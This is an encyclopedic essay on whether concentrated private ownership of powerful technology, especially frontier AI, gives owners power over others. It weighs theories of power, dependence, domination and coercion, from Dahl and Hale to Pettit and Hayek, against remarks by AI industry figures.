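# Whether concentrated private control of powerful technology becomes a form of power over others

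## What it means for an owner to have power over others

Private control of a technology is concentrated when a few companies own it and decide who may use it, at what price and for what purpose. Railways, electricity supply and the telephone all raised the question of whether such control is a form of power over others. Artificial intelligence raises it again because a handful of companies train the frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some philosophers, economists and lawyers hold that whoever owns what other people need already has power over them. Others reply that an owner only has a product to sell, as long as rivals compete and the law is enforced. A newer argument is that the owners of advanced AI may one day no longer need other people's cooperation, which would remove an old restraint on owners.

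Some of the unease comes from people who built the industry. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that power in the field had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that this made him at least somewhat uncomfortable. Angelo (2026) reported the remarks in Fortune, along with Amodei's view that chance played a part in who ended up leading the companies. Gupta, who covered the same conversation for the Indian newspaper Mint, reported that Amodei also complained that governments had not acted on the risks because the public did not know about them.

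Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates went further in an interview that The Economist published on 3 December 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, he predicted that history would be "stunned" by how much power Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk hold. He argued that individual companies could no longer restrain the technology alone and that the government had to step in. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have too* reports that he also spoke of a culture of impunity among technology executives.

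Neither man is a disinterested witness. Amodei runs one of the companies in question. He told Kamath that warnings do not serve its commercial interest, but outsiders can hardly check that. Gates conceded in August 2026 that he might be a flawed messenger (Weise, *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates*). He was in charge of Microsoft during the conduct that led to a finding in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly. Both men's remarks are also testimony and provide no measurements. As reported, neither man specified whom the three executives have power over, or in what matters, so it is hard to say whether Gates is right.

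### Power to do something and power over someone

"Power" can mean two things. Power to do something is the ability to bring about a result, such as curing a disease or proving a theorem. Amodei (2026) used the word in this sense in *The Adolescence of Technology* when he wrote that humanity would soon receive "almost unimaginable power", and he doubted whether social and political institutions were mature enough to handle it. Power over others is the ability to change what other people can do, get or believe, whether or not anyone uses that ability.

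When the power to do something is unevenly spread, those who have it can gain power over those who don't. The only physician in a valley has the power to heal, and because her patients have nowhere else to go, she also has power over them. If every village had a physician, there would be more healing, and each physician would have less power over her patients. Whether more capable AI systems give their owners more power over others therefore also depends on who else has such systems and who needs them.

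The political scientist Robert Dahl gave what became the standard definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In his example, a policeman who sends cars down a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who silently commands them to keep right has none, because they would keep right anyway. Dahl proposed measuring power as the probability that B does the thing if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not. Suppose a firm would rewrite its software with probability 0.9 if its AI supplier withdrew an old model, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The supplier's power over the firm is then 0.7, but only in the matter of rewriting that software. Dahl insisted on specifying this limit, which he called the scope of power. A company might have a great deal of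 power over its customers' software and none over the criminal law.

Dahl's definition needs some care when applied to side effects. Angelo recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins for sales and finance work, and investors who feared that such products would make existing software obsolete sold software shares worth a trillion dollars. The investors did something they would not otherwise have done, but getting someone to do something suggests some ability to steer them, and nothing in the episode suggests that Anthropic could have steered the sale. The episode is good evidence that the company's decisions have large consequences, but rather poor evidence that it has power over investors.

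The political and social theorist Steven Lukes thought Dahl had described only the most visible form of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he distinguished three forms. The first is winning decisions, as when a company lobbies against a bill and the legislature votes it down. The second, which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already described, is setting the agenda, as when no one introduces the bill because its likely sponsors expect the company to move its data centre elsewhere. The third is shaping what people want, as when voters who get most of their information through the company's products never come to want the bill.

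It is hard to prove that someone has shaped what other people want. Observers can see the conflict in a lost vote, but contented people look much the same whether someone has shaped their wants or they have made up their own minds. To tell the cases apart, one has to say what they would have wanted otherwise, and Lukes's appeal to people's "real interests" drew heavy criticism on this point. He kept the idea, but in the second edition (2005) he corrected his earlier definition of power as its exercise, recognizing that power is a capacity its holder may never use. This matters for owners because a supplier may be able to cut off a customer even if it has never done so.

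In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A town with one well depends on the well's owner, and depends on him much less once a second well opens.

A firm's dependence on a supplier is how much the firm would lose by doing without that supplier, which can be roughly estimated. Suppose a firm earns 100 using one company's model, and would earn 95 using the next best but have to spend 10 to switch. Its dependence on its present supplier is 15. If there were no other model and the firm would earn only 60 without one, its dependence would be 40. The supplier can raise its prices by almost that amount and the firm will still do better by staying. When most of a supplier's customers are in this position,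 the supplier has market power, the ability to set prices or terms without losing most of them.

Gates described dependence on a larger scale at an Axios event in San Francisco on the day the interview appeared. Virgilio's *Bill Gates e la previsione catastrofica sull'AI* reports that he rejected the idea that AI has a simple "off switch". He said that once essential services run on AI, shutting it down might interrupt hospitals' electricity supply or leave a country without its cyber defences. But his forecast is about dependence on AI in general, not on a particular seller. A hospital that could not work without AI would not depend much on any one seller if it had five to choose from.

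Emerson's rule applies in both directions. A supplier with three large customers may depend on them as much as they depend on it, and the two dependences then offset each other. The rule also leaves out the effect of law. Households depend almost completely on their water company, but the company can do little with that dependence where a regulator fixes the tariff and forbids disconnection. How far an owner can use other people's need therefore depends on the restraints on the owner as well as on the need. Some philosophers would add that exposure to another's power to interfere is already a wrong, which they call domination, when nothing forces the holder of that power to take one's interests into account.

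### Public goods and the charge of enclosure

Another complaint against the AI companies is that they have taken something that belonged to everyone and now sell it back. This complaint relies on the idea of a public good, which economists define by two tests: one person's use does not diminish the good, and nobody can easily exclude others from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate as an example. A good that fails both tests, such as an oil reserve, is a private good. Ocean fish stocks are common goods, because they can run out and it is hard to keep people from fishing them. Satellite networks are club goods, because the operator can turn users away even though each user leaves no less for the rest.

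AI spans more than one of these classes. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, are a file that anyone who holds it can copy without loss. A company can still keep the file on its own machines and sell only the model's answers, which makes a closed model a club good. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, is close to a public good because its developer cannot recall the copies. Compute, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run models, is an ordinary private good because a chip running one job is unavailable for another and its owner can exclude other users.

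A free copy of a very large model's weights is of limited use to someone without the compute to run it. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker argued for spreading AI capabilities widely instead of concentrating them through regulation. The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* reports Amodei's answer that open weights help but are not enough, because access to large amounts of compute stays with the frontier companies and the big hardware providers. Amodei has an obvious interest in this answer, but his point about compute seems right.

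Among the materials, text on the open web and openly published research come close to passing both tests. But Blomquist and colleagues class academic journals as club goods, presumably because of subscriptions, and copyright may forbid some uses of a text that anyone can read. States can exclude people too. Blomquist and colleagues cite American executive orders of January 2025 on the transfer of AI technology abroad, which they think could split the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

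In *AI and the privatisation of everything* (2023), the education writer Helen Beetham argued that AI companies collect content from public sources and turn it into private assets. The people who wrote the content, or whose data went into it, then become clients, who either pay for a subscription or give the companies their attention and more data. Privatisation here means transferring to private owners a good or task that was open to all or run by the public, and Beetham was as concerned with the tasks as with the texts. Her main example was the British health service, where the data company Palantir was then a leading contender to run a national data platform. She thought the contract would make Palantir something like the service's default operating system. She objected more to the ownership than to the technique, and allowed that the same sort of model could be really useful to teachers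 if their professional bodies owned and managed it.

She also argued that knowledge and capital concentrate through deliberate business strategy and the purchase of other firms, not by accident. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description, although the two may be talking about different things. Amodei's remark about randomness was mainly about which individuals ended up in charge. Luck may well have decided that, but it does not follow that luck made their positions valuable.

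*Dismantling AI capitalism* (Verdegem, 2022) uses the older word enclosure, which recalls the fencing of common land in England. Pieter Verdegem argues that more users bring a company more data, which makes for better models, which attract more users. The same few companies also hire the scarce specialists and own the computing capacity, so the winner tends to take the whole market. Following Jathan Sadowski, he defines data extraction as taking data without meaningful consent or fair compensation. He also singles out the neural network research of Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of it at the University of Toronto, a public university. The public therefore supplied the text and some of the science behind the models, but must now get them from companies that can refuse to sell. Verdegem wrote before ChatGPT and mainly about Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so his argument is more useful for explaining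 how concentration could come about than for showing how far it has gone among today's developers.

A defender of the companies can make a fairly good reply that an encyclopedia article and Hinton's papers are still available after a company has copied them, whereas a fenced field no longer feeds the villagers' cattle. The companies also sell something new, and they paid for the costly part of it, the compute and the specialists' labour. The theory of public goods gives them some support. When nobody can exclude those who do not pay, each party waits for the others to bear the cost, and markets supply too little. Blomquist and colleagues make this point about safety research, but it also applies to AI models, since a company that could not turn anyone away might never have trained one.

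The reply that the original remains intact works for texts but much less well for public services. If a hospital has replaced its own data department with a supplier's platform, the department is no longer there to go back to. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about consent, because using what belongs to people can wrong them even if they still have it afterwards.

An owner's power over others depends on how much people need the technology and what the owner is free to do with it, not on the technology's origins. If people could not do without a company's model, the company would have the same power over them whether it had written all the training text itself and paid for all the research or taken everything from the commons. A company that enclosed all human knowledge to build something nobody needed would have almost no power. Origins bear on who deserves a share of the proceeds,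 and perhaps on who should hold the technology.

### From control to power beyond the market

The argument that ownership becomes power over others has four steps. First, the owner controls who can use the technology. Second, other people depend on the technology and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Third, their dependence lets the owner set terms, including the price and rules about what customers may do. Fourth, those terms, or the wealth they bring in, change things outside the market, such as which laws pass or what people believe.

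An example Angelo mentions shows each step from private control to power over others. On 18 November 1883, the railway companies of the United States and Canada replaced a patchwork of local times with four zones, and many clocks struck noon twice. The companies controlled the lines, and the towns depended on the trains, so they had to accept the companies' timetable. Towns set their clocks to match, though Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918. The companies had power over the towns even though the change was probably a good one.

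Wealth is the other way an owner can gain power outside the market. In his essay, Amodei warns of personal fortunes in the trillions, with political influence to match. Angelo reports that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Doing so would reduce their fortunes but would not change who controls the models.

Any of the links can break. Rivals may train an equally good model, customers may do without it, a regulator may fix the terms, or a legislature may tax the company and ignore its advice. Hardly anyone denies that the companies control their own closed models. People disagree about which of the later links hold, and about whether an owner has power over others simply because they depend on it and nothing restrains it.

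## The view that owning what others need is already power over them

### The law behind an owner's terms

The modern version of this view began as an argument about law. In the early 1920s the American economist Thomas Nixon Carver defended a system in which the government would stop people from compelling one another, prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts, regulate monopoly prices, and leave people to make most other bargains for themselves. The lawyer and economist Robert Hale (1923) replied in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* that Carver's system was full of private compulsion, and that most of it came from property law.

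Hale began by noting that when a government protects property, it forbids everyone except the owner to handle the thing, even without force, and lets the owner lift the ban for anyone he chooses. The owner can therefore ask for something in return. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying release from a legal duty to leave that bag alone.

The peanut buyer could easily have gone without, or gone to another seller. Hale's more serious case is a worker who owns nothing. The worker has to eat, but the law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else. He might grow his own, but in a settled country every piece of ground has an owner. He might make goods to sell, but he would need machinery, and the owners of machinery usually let people use it only if they give up any claim to the product. Although no law orders him to work in a factory, the law forbids him the other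 ways of staying alive unless some owner gives him permission. Hale concluded that the law thereby coerces him into wage work.

How much an owner can demand depends on how bad the alternatives are. If the buyer would rather lose ten cents than go without the peanuts, and nobody else sells any, the seller can charge ten cents. Hale was in effect describing dependence, some forty years before Emerson, and he too saw that it applies in both directions. Customers can keep their money and workers can stay at home, so a good wage is partly the price an employer pays to prevent a walkout. Hale thought that nearly all incomes came from such pressure, and that they differed because some people could do more damage by withholding what they had.

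People who cite Hale today often leave out his insistence that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, a libertarian blog post, both progressive legal scholars and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari quote him to indict capitalism. But Hale also held that handing a factory to public officials or a union would transfer the power to constrain people without increasing or reducing it. His argument does remove one common defence of owners, that regulation restricts freedom while the market does not. If both restrict freedom, one has to compare the restrictions.

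The philosopher Morris Cohen turned the same thought into a claim about government in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), where he wrote that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". Roman lawyers had distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Feudal law, Cohen pointed out, did not separate the two, since a baron who held land also held a court and could decide whom his ward married. He thought the modern distinction hid the power that owners still have over other people. A property right, he argued, is mainly a right to exclude others, so when they need the thing to live, the law gives its owner a limited but real power to make them do what he wants.

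Cohen also noticed powers that reach beyond the two parties to a bargain. When a court rules that a gas company may earn six per cent on its investment, it gives the company part of what society will later produce, which Cohen likened to a power to tax. Manufacturers who standardise and advertise their goods largely determine what everyone else can buy, and bankers influence what gets built by deciding how much to lend. Like Hale, he did not think this was an argument against private property as such. Some form of government is necessary, and he wanted people to judge property law by the standards they would apply to any other form of government.

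One could read Cohen as saying that owners gain whatever power the state gives up. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees with him that property and political sovereignty are alternative forms of government, but rejects the idea that more of one means less of the other. Strong property rights need considerable help from the state, for instance to stop strangers from taking what they have not paid for. This fits Hale's account rather well. A company that keeps a model's weights secret relies on courts to punish anyone who steals the file, so its power to exclude others comes partly from the government, which could attach conditions to that protection.

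### Technology that some people may refuse to others

Hale and Cohen wrote about land, food and factories. The novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1943) made a similar argument about technology in *The Abolition of Man*, using the examples of the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. He argued that what people call "Man's" growing power over nature belongs to only some people, who may or may not let others profit by it. A passenger who buys a flight has not gained the power to fly, any more than someone who pays a porter to carry him has become strong. Those who make the machines, own the materials or license the sale can withhold these technologies from others.

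Lewis's concern extended beyond private ownership. He allowed that public ownership of factories and public control of research would make a difference. But unless there were a world state, one nation would still have power over others, and within each nation majorities would have power over minorities and, in practice, the government over the people. He most feared a state with a science of shaping minds, and a generation that used it to decide what all later generations would value. He thought that people who could choose everyone's values, including their own, would have only impulse left to guide them, even if they were not wicked, so their subjects could only hope for kind impulses.

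Lewis overstated his case when he wrote that each new power won by man is a power over man as well. If a chemist publishes a recipe for a medicine that anyone can make in a kitchen, people gain power over a disease without anyone gaining much power to withhold the treatment. His argument works for technologies that someone can keep others from using, so it applies better to a model that a company keeps on its own machines than to one whose weights are free to download and small enough to run at home.

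The usual objection to all three writers is that refusing to sell is not coercion. A robber leaves his victim worse off than if they had never met, but a seller who refuses leaves the other person no worse off. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that applies especially well to technology. A researcher makes a new drug from ordinary materials and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick argued that the researcher has not made anyone worse off, because others could get the same materials and the drug would not exist without him. People who take this view often make an exception for someone who owns the only water in a desert and who, unlike the researcher, did not make what others need.

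Hale answered with the example of a driver who tells a pedestrian that he will brake when he sees her in the road if she pays him a thousand dollars. Most people would call this a threat, even though he is offering to do something helpful. Hale thought this was because the driver already has a duty to brake. But then whether a refusal is coercive depends on what the owner owes the other person, and the fact that it is a refusal does not settle that. Defining coercion as breaking the law does not help either, because every legal system would then forbid private coercion, including one that lets a single family own all the land.

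A second answer is that a refusal can become harmful over time. If the researcher refuses to sell the drug on the day he invents it, the patients lose nothing. Ten years later, they may have turned down other treatments and planned their lives around the drug, so a refusal would leave them worse off than if he had never sold it to them.

Nozick's example does show that an owner can refuse without wronging anyone, but not that he lacks power over others. The patients' survival depends on the researcher, which gives him power over them even if he is entitled to it and they are lucky that he exists.

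### The kindly master

Hale, Cohen and Lewis left open whether such power is objectionable when its holder uses it well. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, hold that it can be. They object mainly to domination. Philip Pettit, who led the tradition's revival, describes domination in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) as a power to interfere in someone's choices at will, or nearly so. Interference means removing one of a person's options, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things.

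The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master never interferes and lets him marry, trade and travel as he pleases. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be as free as his neighbours. Republicans say he isn't free at all, because he does everything by permission. Unlike a free man, he can travel only while the master stays willing, so he has reason to keep the master happy. In an interview published by the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit said more simply that, for the Romans, having a boss was what made you unfree.

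On Pettit's account, a master's kindness does not end his domination, even if it is a settled moral conviction that everyone who knows him trusts. Interference is then very unlikely, but it still depends on his will. As Thomas Simpson, a critic of the theory, explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Pettit's account holds that only a check from outside the powerful person's will removes domination, and neither good character nor a promise to oneself is such a check.

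A person can also interfere with someone without dominating them. Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only 24 hours after she asks. When she asks and he makes her wait, he interferes with her, but on terms she set. If he kept the key longer because he thought it would be good for her, he would dominate her.

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking about politics but lets her speak freely at election time. The owner of a technology can be in the same position. Suppose a small software firm runs on one company's model and would lose 40 per cent of its earnings without it. The supplier may end the contract at any time, though it has never treated a customer badly. The firm's founders think the supplier's new safety policy is reckless but decide not to say so in public. The supplier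 has done nothing to them and may never learn what they thought. Amodei's expressed discomfort with the concentration of power in his industry would not help these founders, because that check also depends on the will of a powerful person. A law against cutting off critics would help them if courts enforced it.

Pettit thinks domination wrongs a person when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating, moving house or making contracts. He therefore does not object to every bargaining advantage. People need enough protection in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Threats of trivial penalties don't matter much, and social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law. The peanut seller passes this test. Whether an AI company does depends on how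 much its customers would lose and on what stops it from using their need against them. Pettit lists marriage, employment and the relation between corporations and consumers as relations in which domination may arise, but he does not say how common it is in the last.

Republicans disagree about what the outside check has to be. Frank Lovett argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) that domination depends on how hard it is to leave a relationship, how unequal the power in it is, and how little effective rules constrain that power. On his account, a law requiring AI companies to give a year's notice before withdrawing a model would reduce domination simply by binding the companies. Pettit, in his later work, would also ask whether the people affected shared control of the law, since a government that could repeal it at will might itself dominate them. A company's published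 usage policy fails both tests if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

### Improbable threats and possible mobs

Other philosophers think the kindly master shows much less than republicans suppose. Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), hold that others reduce a person's freedom by preventing her from doing things, or to the extent that they probably would prevent her. They count combinations of actions as well as single ones. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a supplier would cut off a customer who criticised it. She can certainly criticise it, and can certainly keep the service if she stays quiet, but she has only a 0.7 chance of criticising it and keeping the service. Her freedom is smaller even if she never criticises the supplier and it never cuts her off.

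Most kindly masters reduce freedom on this measure too, because few of them would tolerate open contempt. The disagreement is about cases where interference is so unlikely that one can ignore it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule the nearby village, but hates the idea and withdraws to live alone. It seems odd to say that the villagers have lost their freedom because of him.

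Pettit first replies that if freedom depended on the probability of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, which Pettit finds absurd. But Carter and Kramer can answer that the flatterer can no longer both travel and keep his dignity, so he has not gained what Pettit thinks he has. Pettit also replies that someone under another's power should worry about interference in proportion to its probability, but has a separate reason to object to being in that person's power, which remains however small the probability becomes. This second reply describes the disagreement accurately but is unlikely to persuade anyone who feels no such objection to the giant.

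In practice the two sides would often recommend the same thing. People outside a company can't estimate very well how likely it is to act against its customers, and an estimate that was right this year may be wrong after a change of chief executive or a bad quarter. Carter and Kramer would also worry about a powerful company that treats people well now but may be sold to someone else.

Simpson raises a different difficulty, that domination may be everywhere. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. In one version, one master is ready to attack but the other two refuse to join in, so the slave plainly depends on their goodwill. In the other, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he would still be sensible to please them and his only protection is their convictions, which don't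 count under Pettit's own rule.

Simpson gives a real-life counterpart, a village in India where members of higher castes once attacked Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste order, for drawing water from a shared well. A strong young Dalit could fight off any single attacker. Suppose every villager comes to reject caste, and he now draws water without worry. The villagers could still overpower him together if they changed their minds. If he is dominated because they could do this, then so is everyone who lives among other people, because some group could always combine against them. Any protection would have to come from other people, who could also combine against them.

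Pettit cannot simply deny that unorganised groups have power, because he relies on citizens' ability to resist their government together to keep the state from dominating them. Simpson presents him with a dilemma. If people who have not yet organised have the power to restrain a state, the three benevolent masters also have the power to attack the slave. If unorganised citizens lack that power, nothing restrains the state. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

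Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, replied that the argument fails, and Pettit has since restated why. An existing agent that can interfere with you dominates you, but the mere possibility that such an agent might one day exist does not. The reformed villagers are not an agent that aims to take the well, and until they know that they could act together, they lack the power to do so. But a group can dominate someone without a formal organisation. If a café is full of hostile racists, and each knows that the others would back him if he told a newcomer to leave, they already dominate the newcomer.

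The reply works fairly well for villagers who have forgotten about caste, but it is less convincing for groups that could organise in a minute. Simpson gives the example of holidaymakers on a beach who can save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. They seem able to save him even before they join hands. How ready a group must be before it dominates anyone is probably a matter of degree, and if so, how far Simpson is right is also a matter of degree.

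An AI company is unlikely to benefit from this uncertainty. It has a board, a chief executive and a legal department, and it knows which accounts it can close, so both sides would count it as an organised agent that can dominate people. The uncertainty matters more for claims about "the AI industry". Suppose four rival companies could ruin a customer if they all refused to serve her. On Pettit's reply, they do not dominate her merely because they could agree to refuse, but they would dominate her if each could count on the others to join in.

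Simpson's conclusion about virtue helps the companies a little. If everyone has to rely on other people's decency, reliance alone cannot make depending on a company's decency objectionable. But nobody can remove the villagers' ability to combine without also removing their ability to defend one another. A legislature can limit a company's power to cut off its customers while sacrificing much less, so there is less reason to tolerate that power.

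Niko Kolodny (2023) would abandon the concept of domination altogether. He thinks people rightly resent being ranked below another human being, which he calls subordination. Pettit explains that on this view a company cannot subordinate anyone, though its executives might, because a person cannot rank below a corporate body. Inequalities of power also matter less to Kolodny when they are occasional, limited in scope or easy to escape. Pettit objects that Kolodny's view makes too much depend on attitudes. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. If he were entirely well-disposed and sorry to have that power, she would no longer be subordinated in Kolodny's sense, but she would still need his permission. Pettit seems right about Nora, whose difficulty was partly that she could not easily leave.

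### Employers, contractors and the freedom to leave

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the economist Tyler Cowen disagree mainly about how far workers' ability to leave a job removes their employer's power over them. In *Private Government* (2017), Anderson argued that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. She calls such a government private when those who take the orders have no say in how it runs and no standing to hold it to account. Most American workplaces fit this description. Her examples include poultry workers whose supervisors denied them toilet breaks. Since American employers may generally dismiss workers for almost any reason, their authority can also extend to what workers say and do at home.

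Cowen replied in the same volume that workers can leave, so a firm that treats them badly has to pay more to keep them. Competition for workers therefore restrains employers even where the law does not. He added that many of the rules Anderson dislikes protect workers from one another, and that workers may prefer a firm that dismisses an abusive colleague to one that tolerates him. Anderson answered that Mussolini was still a dictator although Italians could emigrate. A right to leave may give a ruler some reason to behave better, but those who stay still have no say in his decisions.

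Both seem partly right. Suppose a worker would lose a month's wages by changing jobs. Her employer can mistreat her roughly up to the point where she would rather lose that money than stay. If changing jobs cost her only a day's wages, he could do very little to her, and she might not care that she had no vote. So the disagreement is partly about facts, and the answer will differ between a software engineer in a boom and a poultry worker in a town with one plant. But Anderson's complaint still partly holds when leaving costs little, because if every employer reserves the right to dismiss people for their politics, a worker who changes jobs can still be dismissed for hers.

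Hale's propertyless worker is in a similar position, since he can refuse any one employer but has to work for somebody. Pettit's reply to Simpson makes it hard for republicans to say who dominates him, because competing employers who have agreed on nothing are not a single agent. Pettit argues that nobody is to blame for some injustices, and that the complaint then goes to the state, which can correct them. If the state gave the worker enough to live on, others could not exploit his need to get him to accept a contract that let them dominate him. The same would apply to customers choosing among several AI companies that all reserved the right to close accounts without giving a reason.

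In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli argues that private firms lack the authority to do the state's work, such as running prisons or deciding who receives welfare, even when they do it well. Her objection differs from the usual one, that firms do this work badly or cut corners for profit, and it doesn't depend on the difficulty of leaving. She draws on Kant, who thought people need a state because without one each person would decide by his own judgement what others are entitled to. Public officials can settle such matters for everyone because they act under a public mandate and in the name of all. A contractor who must use discretion to decide who counts as disabled is making rules for other people as a private party, which brings back the condition the state was meant to end.

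One might object that officials also use discretion, often with little supervision, and that a detailed contract can bind a firm more tightly than a vague statute binds a civil servant. Cordelli's best answer is that no contract can foresee every case, so somebody has to interpret it, and it matters in whose name they do so. Her argument would apply to a ministry that let a company's model decide benefit claims, if the company's choices determined the outcome of doubtful cases, but not to a company that sold the same model to novelists. It therefore supports a complaint about privatising public tasks, but has little bearing on ownership in general.

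### What the argument establishes about AI companies

Seth Lazar has done much of the philosophical work of applying these ideas to computing. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), he observed that many of people's dealings with one another now pass through software, as when a platform decides which posts a reader sees. Whoever designs the software can shape those dealings without giving anyone an order. Lazar holds that good results are not enough to justify such power. It also matters whether those who hold it are entitled to it and whether they use it by proper procedures. The objection to the kindly master therefore applies to a well-run platform too.

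Lazar shows that companies can have a kind of governing power that older theories about masters and employers tend to miss. His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how much of this power any company has. It also fits platforms that connect people better than it fits a company that sells a model to a bank, because the bank's customers may never deal with one another through the model. This difference may shrink as people come to rely on AI agents to find information and deal with others for them.

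In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, urged people to ask less about whether chatbots are useful and more about whether the unaccountable power of the companies behind them is good for society. It pointed out that many people encounter AI because an employer or public agency uses it on them, not because they chose it. This is an important correction to the idea that people can shop around, since a job applicant who doesn't know which algorithm rejected her can't look for a firm with a better one.

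But this power belongs first to the employer, which could reject the applicant before it bought any software and could replace the software next year. The developer also has power over her only if its own decisions affect what happens to applicants and employers cannot easily undo those decisions. The report was also written to rally opposition to the companies, so readers should check its examples before treating them as typical.

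Marciniak (2026), a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, makes the most explicit attempt to say when market power becomes rule over others. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, he argues that a company governs privately when its contracts and technical choices settle matters of social importance and the people affected can hardly negotiate. A company's terms of service, for example, may determine what research is allowed, how long it keeps data and when it suspends an account. He thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when the service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available.

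These conditions put the republican idea in terms a regulator could use. Dependence combines the importance of the service with the difficulty of replacing its provider. Opacity and the lack of review mean that nothing outside the company forces it to consider the interests of the people affected. But Marciniak states that concentration does not in itself violate human rights, and that large firms can provide reliable services and make sophisticated tools widely available.

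Marciniak's best example may be universities. Researchers who cannot afford enough computing power accept cloud credits and partnerships from the companies, and then find it harder to study or challenge those companies' claims about their models. This can happen without any threat. Even if a company sincerely wants to support independent research, a laboratory that would have to stop work without its credits has a reason to avoid research that challenges the company. Marciniak says such dependence may steer research, and his caution is appropriate because he doesn't report how many topics researchers dropped.

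Marciniak's article is a narrative review that uses cases to trace how concentration might affect rights. It does not measure the overall effect. Several of the cases concern data centres. Ireland changed its rules for connecting them to the electricity grid because demand was growing so fast, and in parts of London a shortage of grid capacity has delayed new housing. These effects harm other people, but they come from how much electricity the companies buy. A family waiting for a flat in west London may not need any company's model, and a steelworks that used as much power would delay the flat just as long. The data centres are better evidence of power over the officials who plan the grid, because, as Marciniak notes, a few very large customers can influence those plans while remaining free to build in another country.

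## The view that competition keeps owners from ruling anyone

### Other sellers and other employers

Customers and workers can often leave a large company, just as the company can move its data centres elsewhere. The American economist Milton Friedman based a defence of private ownership on this freedom to leave. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he argued that shoppers can turn to other sellers, sellers to other customers, and workers to other employers, which protects each of them from any one party they deal with. No official has to oversee each bargain, and people can trade without approving of one another, since someone buying bread doesn't know whether a communist or a fascist grew the wheat.

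Friedman began with a simple economy of independent households. Each has some resources and can always produce for itself, so it trades only when it expects to gain. He thought people in a modern economy also trade only when they expect to gain, as long as firms are private and each person is effectively free to refuse any particular exchange. Hale's propertyless worker does not fit the household model, because he cannot produce for himself.

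Friedman also argued that private wealth restrains the state. He thought one person could make a fortune without reducing anyone else's, but that political power had something like a fixed total, so a country could have many millionaires but hardly more than one dominant leader. If the government also controls the jobs and the money, its opponents have nothing to live on. In a capitalist country, they need to convince only a few rich people to fund them, and radical movements have often relied on such patrons, including Friedrich Engels. By contrast, according to Friedman, Winston Churchill could not speak on British radio from 1933 until the war because the BBC, a government monopoly, thought him too controversial.

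In the Churchill example, the broadcaster's monopoly mattered as much as its public ownership. A private company with the only radio licence could have kept him off the air just as easily. Rich patrons restrain a government only if there are enough of them to disagree with one another and they don't depend on its favour. Friedman warned against combining economic and political power, so his argument supports having many separate owners more than private ownership as such.

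In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that a millionaire who employs him has much less power over him than the lowest-ranking official who can use the state's force to decide how he may live. He also argued that a central planning board would hold more power than private boards of directors hold between them, because dividing power reduces the total. For example, if ten firms each offer a tenth of the jobs in a town, a worker dismissed by one can still look for work at the other nine. If one owner bought all ten, he could threaten to shut her out of every job in town.

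*Another Road to Serfdom* (2016), an economics working paper, argues that Hayek saw only the state as a threat, when any concentration of power is dangerous. This may be a fair criticism of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), but Hayek later described a private owner who could coerce people without holding any office.

### The only spring in the oasis

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek defined coercion rather narrowly, as threatening someone with harm so that doing what the coercer wants becomes that person's least painful option. A famous painter who will paint a portrait only for a very high fee does not coerce anyone, even though nobody else can paint that portrait. Hayek said the same of any seller, including a monopolist, whose goods people can do without.

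Hayek's exception is the owner of a spring in an oasis. People have settled there expecting always to be able to get water at a reasonable price. Then another spring dries up, and to survive they have to do whatever the remaining owner demands. Hayek called this a clear case of coercion. A monopolist has such power only if he can withhold a supply that is crucial to people's existence or to preserving what they most value. Hayek thought such cases were rare, though he allowed that a manager in a mining town might tyrannise a worker he disliked.

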